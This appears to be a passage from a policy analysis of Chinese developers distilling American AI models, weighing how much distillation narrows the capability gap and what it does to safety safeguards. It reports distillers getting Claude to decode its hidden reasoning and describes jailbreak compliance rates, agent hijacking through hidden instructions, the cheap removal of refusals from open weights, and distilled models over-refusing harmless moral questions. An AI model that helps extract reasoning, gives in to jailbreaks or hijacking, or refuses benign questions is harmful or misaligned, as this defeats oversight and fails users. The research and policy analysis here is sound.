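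The compute saving factor makes the disagreement more precise. If the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the followers are seven months behind, everything that helps the followers, including distillation, must have a combined factor of about 3.3 if the leaders have 16 times as much compute, or 2.1 if they have ten times as much. The months saved are proportional to the logarithm of the factor, so distillation accounts for more than half of them if its own factor is above the square root of the total, which is about 1.8 for the 16-fold gap and 1.4 for the tenfold gap.

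The official would be right if distillation shrinks a compute gap severalfold, as Epoch AI tentatively guesses. But some researchers argue that a teacher model mostly supplies a starting point for reinforcement learning. In that case, the factor could be as low as 1.2, and distillation would be a minor contributor. Most evidence available to outsiders is too coarse to distinguish a factor of 1.2 from a factor of 3.

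### The steady lag

Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones for some time, and Mahmood (2026) treats this steady lag as a sign of copying. Mahmood wrote the report, *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, for the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to the Trump administration. Crediting an analyst named Chan, Mahmood argues that a steady lag fits a cycle of a few months, from harvesting an American model to releasing a Chinese one, better than it fits independent innovation. Mahmood thinks the American lead might be far longer than seven months without distillation, because China lacks the chips and concentrated talent to match the best American developers.

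Epoch AI weakly guesses that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the overall compute gap has not changed much.

Both explanations predict that the follower's capability curve is the leader's curve shifted later by a fixed number of months. Let K(t) be the leader's capability at time t. A follower that copies with a cycle of c months has capability K(t − c). A follower with 1/R of the leader's effective compute has the capability the leader had when the leader's effective compute was at that level. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, that was 12 ln(R) / ln(g) months ago, so the follower's capability is K(t − 12 ln(R) / ln(g)). At g = 15, an effective compute ratio of 4.9 produces the same lag as a seven-month copying cycle.

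The predictions differ only when conditions change. The table starts from a lag of seven months and takes each explanation in its pure form:

| Change | Pure copying cycle | Pure compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders' compute advantage doubles | Lag stays at 7 months | Lag rises to about 10 months |
| The leaders' growth speeds up from g = 15 to g = 30 | Lag stays at 7 months | Lag falls to about 5.6 months |
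| Followers lose access to their teachers | Lag grows by a month each month | Lag stays at 7 months |

One of these changes may have happened already. By Epoch AI's figures, the gap in training compute between the largest Chinese and foreign language models widened by a factor of about 1.7 a year up to January 2025. At g = 15, that should have added about two months to the lag each year. The lag did not grow, which counts against the pure compute explanation. But Epoch AI cautions that it lacks good data on total compute budgets. Reasoning models also arrived in this period, and they improved efficiency far more than most innovations do.

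Other kinds of copying can also take only a few months. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Once a leader has shown that a method works, rivals know where to put their effort, which would produce a steady lag even if nobody trained on the leader's answers.

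### Uneven strengths

Another approach is to look for signs of distillation in what Chinese models are good at. They do better on science and programming than on abstract puzzles, but CNAS considers this inconclusive because distillation and a focus on profitable skills would both produce that pattern.

Knowing which skills a follower distilled doesn't show how much of its progress came from distillation. Anthropic says that Alibaba's campaign targeted agent work, software engineering and long tasks. Alibaba had strong commercial reasons to improve those skills anyway, and it presumably chose its prompts with the same priorities as the rest of its training. A cleaner test would be a case where a provider blocked distillation of one valuable skill but not another, and the follower's progress slowed only on the blocked one.

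Tuning for public benchmarks is a third possible cause. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro came much closer to American models on public tests than on private ones, so some of the apparent closeness in programming may come from this tuning rather than from the models' ability.

The uneven profile also fits poorly with Anthropic's claim that distillation transfers a general reasoning ability that improves a student model on nearly every task. If that is true, a heavily distilled model should also improve on abstract puzzles. Either the transfer is narrower than Anthropic believes, or something other than distillation explains much of the unevenness.

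### Volume against strength

If distillation drives followers' progress, the companies that collect the most should have the best models, other things being equal. For three developers it is possible to compare a count of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to them with a measured lag:

| Developer | Attributed exchanges with Claude | Model | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 by February 2026 | V4 Pro, tested in April | 8 months (CAISI) |
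| Zhipu | 3.4 million over 17 days in June and July | GLM-5.2, June | 6 months (CAISI) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million by February, then 23 million from May to July | Kimi K3, July | 4.4 to 5.3 months (scaling01) |

The order matches the distillation account's prediction, but the comparison is weak. CAISI used its own tests, while scaling01 used the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zhipu probably collected many of its exchanges too late to use in GLM-5.2, and Moonshot's second count runs past the release of Kimi K3. On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was only one month ahead of DeepSeek's model.

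Alibaba doesn't fit the pattern well. It had 151 million exchanges from May to July, about 44 times as many as Zhipu, yet the US government's testing body rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cyber tasks to date, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Cyber skill is only one measure, and Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has lately leaned towards keeping its models closed, so the rating may not cover Alibaba's best model.

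The counts are also unreliable as a measure of how much each company distilled. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges took 14 days, and at that rate it would have reached about 80 million in three months, well above Moonshot's count. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in Alibaba's pool were passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so some traffic may appear under the wrong company. Anthropic also can't count exchanges with other companies' models. OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, with a core group linked to Moonshot, as International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reported. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's skills and released its weights, the others can distill from that model freely. A company with no attributed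 exchanges could therefore still have learned a good deal from Claude.

Even with exact counts, the number of exchanges a company collects might not track the strength of its models. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. If the benefit levels off early, a company with 150 million exchanges gains little over one with ten million. The number also depends on a company's budget and need, since a company that has fallen behind has more reason to collect.

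The measured strength of a follower's model can also be wrong. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, like Moonshot, silently passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as its own, and that DeepSeek did this for users of certain programming tools, including Claude Code. Anyone who tested a model through those channels may have measured Claude without knowing it. Testers who download the weights and run the model themselves avoid this problem.

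### What the developers say they did

The best-documented case of independent work is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason without example solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the pretrained model, V3, from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME 2024 math exam. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, so a follower could get most of R1's ability on this test without a rival's reasoning traces.

R1-Zero does not show that V3, the model it started from, was free of American influence. A US House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation to build both V3 and R1. Mahmood adds that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, and takes this as a sign that much of its training data came from OpenAI. In the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek wrote that V3's pretraining text came from the web, that some pages contained many answers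 written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not deliberately added such answers. Either explanation could account for V3 calling itself ChatGPT, and outsiders can't check its training text.

DeepSeek's later behaviour suggests that teacher data is still useful to a company that can do without it. Anthropic says that by July 2026 DeepSeek was extracting Claude's hidden reasoning on a large scale. R1-Zero shows that DeepSeek could make progress alone, but it gives little evidence of how much faster the company progressed with teacher data.

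Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture and not from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Both could have contributed, because a better architecture makes pretraining more efficient, while a teacher model's answers mostly help in post-training.

American officials made the opposite claim with no more evidence. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. @IT's *AIにもサプライチェーン管理が必要？* (2026) pointed out that he gave no source or technical grounds. In its own description of Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic said that the vast majority of the forwarded customer requests went to Opus.

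The most specific outside test of Kimi K3 supports neither side fully. According to Colville's *Moonshot, Revisited*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that Moonshot had trained the model on data from an older Claude model but not from frontier ones like Fable 5. If so, Moonshot did use Claude's output, but anything Kimi K3 can do beyond that older model came from somewhere else. Users also posted screenshots in which Kimi K3 called itself Claude, but these are poor evidence of distillation because a model can pick up the name from web text and some of Moonshot's customers really were talking to Claude.

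Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, met three senior Moonshot researchers in Beijing in April. He left doubting the accusation that they couldn't innovate by themselves, but warned that the company was on a charm offensive and that one meeting couldn't settle the question.

CNAS relies more on companies' behaviour than on statements. It argues that the companies are capable and face fierce competition, so spending this much on distillation without a return would be a remarkable strategic error. It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". This spending is weaker evidence than it seems, because MiniMax's exchanges with Claude probably cost only a few per cent of its annual spending on R&D compute, and a company would pay that for a modest improvement. The spending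 suggests that distillation is worth at least that much to MiniMax, but sets no upper limit.

### After the autumn defences

A sudden loss of access to American models should be more informative, because it would affect followers' progress differently if that progress came purely from copying than if it depended only on the compute ratio. Something like this began in autumn 2026. On 12 October Anthropic said its new defences had cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%.

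The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic put the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract at "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Companies had exploited the coded reference that Claude's API returns in place of its hidden reasoning. They saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. Anthropic now restricts how reasoning data moves between accounts and runs a two-stage filter to block extraction attempts. It also bans or limits persistent abusers and, since 24 September, bills them for some blocked requests. Ordinary answers and records of tool use remain available to anyone who can get an account.

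Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the result depends on Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so the figure would miss a distiller with a new method. The exchanges that still get through could also be useful. Anthropic's September totals come to about 190 million exchanges. If the cut applied to all of them, a remaining 10% would be 19 million, more than the 16 million that Anthropic reported with alarm in February. A remaining 1% would be 1.9 million, over twice the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train the small models distilled from R1. Followers also still have everything they collected before October.

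The first reported effect of safeguards against distillation was on Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Reuters reported on 26 November that the company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not yet done so. One person familiar with the matter said this was partly because the safeguards were becoming more effective, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Reuters presented this as a sign that the safeguards had slowed Chinese AI development.

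That conclusion rests on one unnamed person's account, and the delay was small. The story appeared four days before the end of November, and the same person said Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, a delay of weeks. The person expected a longer delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond, because of a US rule of 19 November on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

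The new rule is a poor explanation for a delay that had already happened. The rule had been in force for only a week, and the Commerce Department has given some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, VOA reports. Zhipu could have been preparing for it, though. VOA also reports that Zhipu has been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips, and trouble with new hardware could delay a model of about 3 trillion weights regardless of anything Anthropic did.

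There is another reason to doubt that safeguards delayed GLM-5.5 for long. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation should mainly affect the post-training of intermediate releases, while limits on compute should affect the large pretraining runs behind flagships. GLM-5.5 is a flagship, and GLM-5.4 is the intermediate release. GLM-5.4 came out on 23 November, and Zhipu says that a new design lets its 750 billion weights match models of two to three trillion. If Chan is right, the defences should have affected GLM-5.4 more than GLM-5.5, yet they delayed GLM-5.5 and did not stop GLM-5.4. GLM-5.4 may still be weaker than it would have been without the defences, but nobody outside Zhipu can know that.

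The Information reported in October, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences, and had relied heavily on it to train DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. International Business Times UK noted that no published logs, account records or training data supported the claim. OpenAI has since strengthened its own protections. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54% of the time and from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra 0.2% of the time.

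GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Reuters story, reports that Moonshot then began using models from Google and Meta. If the reports are accurate, Moonshot values teacher data enough to keep looking for it, despite its denial over Kimi K3. In that case, the defences would have taken away the followers' preferred teachers but left them others, so any slowdown in autumn 2026 would measure only the difference between a better teacher and a worse one, not how followers progress without distillation.

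Six weeks was also too short for the defences to have much visible effect. Models take several months to go from data collection to release, so one released in November probably learned mostly from data collected before the defences. The effect should be clearer in models released in the first half of 2027, but by then the rule on foreign data centres will also be affecting the same companies.

Comparing companies might help to separate the two causes. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips. If only Moonshot and Alibaba slow down in 2027, the rule is the more likely cause. If DeepSeek slows just as much, losing access to teacher models becomes a better explanation. The comparison will be imperfect because DeepSeek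 is also moving to Huawei's chips and companies can buy data from each other's suppliers.

### The experiment that outsiders can't run

The decisive test would be to train the same follower model with and without the distilled data. Outsiders can't run this test because, as CNAS points out, they lack the follower's model and data. The answers the follower collected are also scattered across several American hosts. The cost is rising too, and Epoch AI projects that a training run on this scale will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

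American providers could partly measure how much distillation helps by training an open-weight model on their records of the exchanges they detected. OpenAI's study of cyber skills has a similar design, with each training run starting from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student learns from the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and tool-use records, which users normally see. OpenAI then tests how much more cyber capability the student gains when it also gets the teacher's exact reasoning traces. This isolates the value of the traces, which matters for judging defences that protect them. It doesn't measure the value of distillation as a whole, because the baseline student is already learning from the teacher.

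A proper experiment would also have to specify what the follower does instead of distilling. If it trains without the distilled data and replaces it with nothing, the gap between the two models will be large. But a real company that lost access to its teacher model would hire experts to write examples, learn from an open-weight model, or have its own model make many attempts and keep the successful ones. The experiment therefore needs a third version of the model, for which the follower uses the same money and compute on the best substitute. The official who called distillation the main reason may have been comparing it with no replacement, and the people close to Chinese developers may have been comparing it with the best substitute, in which case both could be right.

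The followers could run all three versions at small scale, and they probably run at least the first two when deciding which data to use. They have little reason to publish the results, because a large effect would support the American accusations and outsiders would find a small one hard to verify.

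## What happens to safeguards

American companies object to distillation on safety as well as commercial grounds. In its February 2026 account, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". Two sentences later it made the weaker claim that they are "unlikely to retain" the protections of American systems. It published no test results to support either claim. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a review for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, says only that distilled models may not retain these protections.

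### What can pass through an API

A provider protects its models in several places. During post-training, it teaches the model to refuse certain requests. It also runs separate programs that filter requests and replies, and it monitors traffic for signs of misuse. It decides who may open an account and closes accounts that break its rules.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | Can a student learn it from answers? |
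|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the model's weights | Yes, if the training text contains refusals |
| Filters and monitoring | On the provider's servers | No |
| Account rules | At sign-up and billing | No |

The training text probably contains few refusals, so the student has few examples from which to learn when to refuse. A follower that wants a better programming model asks the teacher programming questions, which the teacher rarely refuses, and discards any reply that doesn't solve the task.

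Anthropic also warned that dangerous capabilities could spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". The phrase poorly describes what happens when a follower pretrains its own model and then trains it on Claude's answers, because Claude keeps its refusals and the follower's model had none to begin with. If the finished model helps with harmful requests, its developer did too little safety training. Stripping out protections means training the refusals out of a model that already has them, on purpose or by accident, and any user can do this to a model with open weights.

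### Refusals after further training

Several research groups have measured accidental loss of safeguards in small models. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, started with three models that their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They distilled a larger model from the same family into each one, using about 15,000 harmless instructions, and counted how often the students complied with harmful requests from four benchmarks. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same three models on the same data without a teacher. For each student, the table shows the benchmark on which distillation did the most damage.

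| Student | Benchmark | Complied before | After fine-tuning without a teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Fine-tuning without a teacher weakened refusals in Gemma and Qwen as much as distillation did, so the teacher's influence can't be the main cause in those models. Training on helpful answers alone seems to be enough to weaken refusals. Only the Llama student's refusals weakened clearly more with a teacher. The damage also varied by benchmark, and no distilled student complied with more than 6% of requests on AdvBench. A plainer text format during training limited Gemma's rise on SORRY-Bench to 19.2%, but Llama still reached 29.8% on HarmBench.

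These students were tiny, and they learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Followers have only the teacher's text, so the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is more relevant to them. It suggests that a follower should do its safety training, or repeat it, after training on the teacher's answers.

Other behaviour can improve or worsen. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped answers to 10.5% of harmless prompts, against 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. They also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, against 0.5%. But in one test of whether models reveal private data, the distilled models did so 50% of the time, against 97% for the ordinary models.

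Distillation can also teach a student safe behaviour if the developer wants it to. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, and the students learned its safety behaviour without the excessive caution. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 gained 25.3% in safety after training on data from another model, Qwen3-8B. But training on another model's data consistently made students worse at reasoning, which gives a follower competing on reasoning benchmarks a motive to do less of this training. *ThinkSafe* avoided the loss by having each model write its own safety examples.

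### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student can also pick up a trait that never appears in its training text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. A student fine-tuned only on the numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats as well. The researchers found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

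A simplified calculation shows why this can happen when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose that giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On any prompt, the teacher's raw scores then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how the scores respond to small changes in the weights. One training step that reduces the squared difference, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

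η JᵀJΔ

The component of this change along Δ is proportional to η|JΔ|², which is never negative. Training therefore never moves the student away from the trait, whatever the prompt is about, and usually moves it closer. The argument would fail if the student started from different weights, because its J would be different and Δ would have no particular meaning for it.

A teacher's lost refusals can spread in this way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to varying degrees. They had the teachers answer 1,000 harmless prompts, then trained copies of the original models on the answers. Control students learned from the unaltered teachers. The researchers tested all the students on 100 harmful prompts and calculated the share of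 the teacher's loss that each student took on:

(student − control student) / (weakened teacher − original teacher)

The most weakened Qwen teacher complied with 92% of the harmful prompts, up from 4%. Its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for the control, so the student took on (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 61%, of the teacher's loss of safeguards. The Llama students' safeguards lasted longer as their teacher was weakened. When the teacher complied with 45% of the prompts, the student complied with only 5%. Once the teacher complied with 94% or more, the student took on 25% to 32% of the teacher's loss.

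Moonshot and DeepSeek pretrain their own models, so they shouldn't inherit hidden traits from Claude in this way. König and colleagues note that the effect may not carry over between different base models. They also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to that technique, in which case it may not appear when a developer trains all the weights. The calculation above doesn't settle this, because it gives the direction of the change but not its size. The risk is more realistic for a small developer that fine-tunes a popular open model on text from someone else's altered version of that model.

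### How follower models perform

Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, described Anthropic's accusation against its rivals as part of a long debate over what counts as fraud and what is standard practice. Independent tests of the followers' models are more useful than a competitor's claim, but CAISI, which ran several of these tests, also has the task of advancing American leadership in AI.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. Some of the tests used public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other banned tasks 95% to 100% of the time when given these prompts, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models.

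Later tests found large differences among Chinese models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) measured how often models complied with harmful requests:

| Model | Without jailbreaks | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | 1.3% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7% | 45.3% |

Without jailbreaks, Anthropic's Claude models and DeepSeek-V3.2 all scored close to zero. With jailbreaks, another version of V3.2 complied almost five times as often as DeepSeek-V3.2. A difference this large between one company's models suggests that a developer's post-training choices matter more than whether it distilled from American models.

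To assess GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to work as an agent and build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. These tasks were not framed as openly malicious, and defenders build exploits too. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network.

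Agents face another kind of attack, called hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or website that the agent reads. CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. GLM-5.2 did much better, resisting all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. It also resisted attacks that an automated system kept refining for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models.

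In these tests of refusals and hijacking, CAISI left the American providers' filters on and added none to the Chinese models. This matches how people would use the models if they ran the Chinese ones themselves, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from trained refusals rather than filters. None of the tests compares a distilled model with an otherwise identical one that wasn't trained on a rival's outputs. The tests support the claim that some followers' models have weak safeguards, but not that distillation is the reason.

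### What open weights change

Anyone who downloads a model can train its refusals away, and no provider can filter its use or close the user's account. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of compute. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

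Open models built without distillation have the same weakness. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that closed models share it. In 2024, researchers undid the refusals of Meta's open Llama-2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, the latter through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights leaves the main vulnerability in place. This goes too far, because a provider that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data, test the resulting model and refuse to run it, and nobody can do this for weights on someone else's computer.

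Distillation worsens this problem mainly by making it arrive sooner. Without distillation, followers would still release open models with removable refusals, but those models would be less capable on any given date. Experts estimate that distillation saves Chinese developers three to six months, which is also a rough estimate of how much sooner dangerous capabilities become available without enforceable safeguards.

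### Cyber and biology

Cyber capability is spreading quickly. In the joint test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. In a separate set of 41 exploit tasks, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average. By September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had found Zhipu's newest model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. The committee did not name the developer, which presumably competes with Zhipu.

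Cyber skills are hard to keep out of a model. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on Moonshot's cyber benchmark by 9.5 points. The model still scored 81, against 33 for its predecessor, and Moonshot's team attributed the gain to better general programming data. Artificial Analysis, an evaluation company, found that the model refused none of the cyber questions it posed on safety grounds.

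The campaigns that Anthropic reported also mainly targeted programming and agent work. It is reasonable to infer that distilling these skills improves a follower's hacking ability even if the follower never asks about hacking. Moonshot has not said how much of its programming data, if any, came from American models.

Criminals already use follower models. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The House committee describes breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, where the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Neither case shows that the model learned the relevant skills from an American one.

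The evidence on biology is thinner. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a CNAS report, says DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, against a human average of 22.6%. The score doesn't show how much of this skill R1 learned from another company's model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models it tested. But CAISI measured only compliance and detail, so a long wrong answer could count as much as a correct one.

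Distillation seems to pass on skills more easily than facts, so it probably spreads biological capability more slowly than cyber capability. But if Anthropic is right that a student model can gain dangerous capabilities from unrelated exchanges, filtering biology questions out of API traffic would do little to limit those capabilities.

### Military use

In February, Anthropic said foreign developers could put distilled models to military use, but it named no case. Cheung looked for cases in dozens of Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026. In one, members of a unit of the People's Liberation Army, possibly part of its Rocket Force, distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code. They reported no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision. Summarising code is routine software work, and GPT-3.5 was an old model by then. Cheung points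 out that the papers lag one to two years behind the work they describe, so they show the minimum these groups can do.

Cheung also reports that researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, improved a model with answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT. Most of the surveillance research in the review involves distilling Chinese models, for example to identify faces on street cameras. An apparent exception is a classifier that its developers distilled from Claude and proposed for monitoring social media. This is hard to check because Cheung's citation leads to a paper on attacks against military command systems. A few of the other citations also seem to be mixed up.

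There is better evidence that the Chinese military wants followers' models. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo, cites a study of more than 9,000 PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, which found that the military was seeking AI systems, including DeepSeek's. It also cites an October 2025 Jamestown report that DeepSeek's models were in use in military and public-security settings. However, the CNAS report that Huxiu translated says energy use and slow responses have kept leading Chinese models from wide military deployment.

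These findings would show that American capabilities have reached Chinese weapons or intelligence systems only if DeepSeek's military usefulness depends on what it learned from American models, and no source demonstrates that. Cheung calls distillation's role in China's AI industry problematic but "not decisive". The PLA could also have used DeepSeek's open weights even if DeepSeek had never sent a request to an American company.

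### Safeguards that followers build

Distillation has helped Chinese developers build some of their own content rules into their models. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write politically acceptable alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its models to steer away from censored topics.

Chinese developers have also recently begun to limit cyber misuse. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Outsiders can't easily tell how thorough the developers' work is.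 Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* found that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies.

Alibaba has gone further and released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights, which lets it filter requests, monitor use and close accounts, as American providers do.

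## Distillation beside weight theft, open release and independent research

Alibaba also made its newest Qwen model harder for rivals to copy by keeping the weights private. Followers can gain capability by at least five routes. Besides distillation, they can steal a model's weights, download openly released weights, work out a method from published research and other public clues, or hire people who already know it. The table's speed for distillation comes from the cycle times in the earlier example, and the other entries are rough judgements.

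| | Distillation | Weight theft | Open release | Research and reverse engineering | Movement of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What passes | Behaviour | The whole model | The whole model | Know-how | Know-how |
| How complete | Partial | Complete for one version | Complete for one version | Partial, often without the details | What the person knows |
| Compute still needed | Enough to pretrain and train a student | Enough to run the model | Enough to run the model | Enough for a full training run and some experiments | Enough for a full training run and fewer experiments |
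| Speed | 2.5 to 5 months | Days to use, but perhaps a year to steal | Days | Months | Months |
| Repeat for each generation? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not while the method stays useful | Not while the method stays useful |
| Who can stop it | Providers and cloud companies, partly | The owner, perhaps with government help | The developer, before release only | The developer, before publication only | The employer, partly |

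Distillation has the most detailed public record. In September 2026 three US agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory and listed the American models each firm had targeted since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Model providers can only partly stop distillation because they don't see all of it. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share the text with model providers. CNAS points out that Amazon may therefore hold evidence of distillation that Anthropic can't see.

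Theft and open release have almost the same entries because both give the receiver a complete model that works immediately. They differ in which models are available. Leaders keep their best models closed, so a follower that only downloads models has to settle for older ones. In early 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap that Epoch AI compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

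Downloading an open model still saves a large amount of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOPs to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The model scores 148.2 on the index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, which was released almost six months earlier. Even the much larger Kimi K3 needs few chips to run. At one byte per weight, its 2.8 trillion weights would fit in the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, though running it takes some extra memory.

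### Know-how without the model

Know-how requires the most compute from the receiver but stays useful the longest. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, includes the example of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published would not have gained a model to run, but could have used the method to improve every model they trained afterwards.

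Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A follower whose know-how is a year out of date therefore needs about three times the compute. Catching up would shorten its lag by 4.9 months if the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the same reduction as from a distillation saving factor of three.

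The follower gets those months only if it has the chips to use the methods. In leaked comments to investors, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

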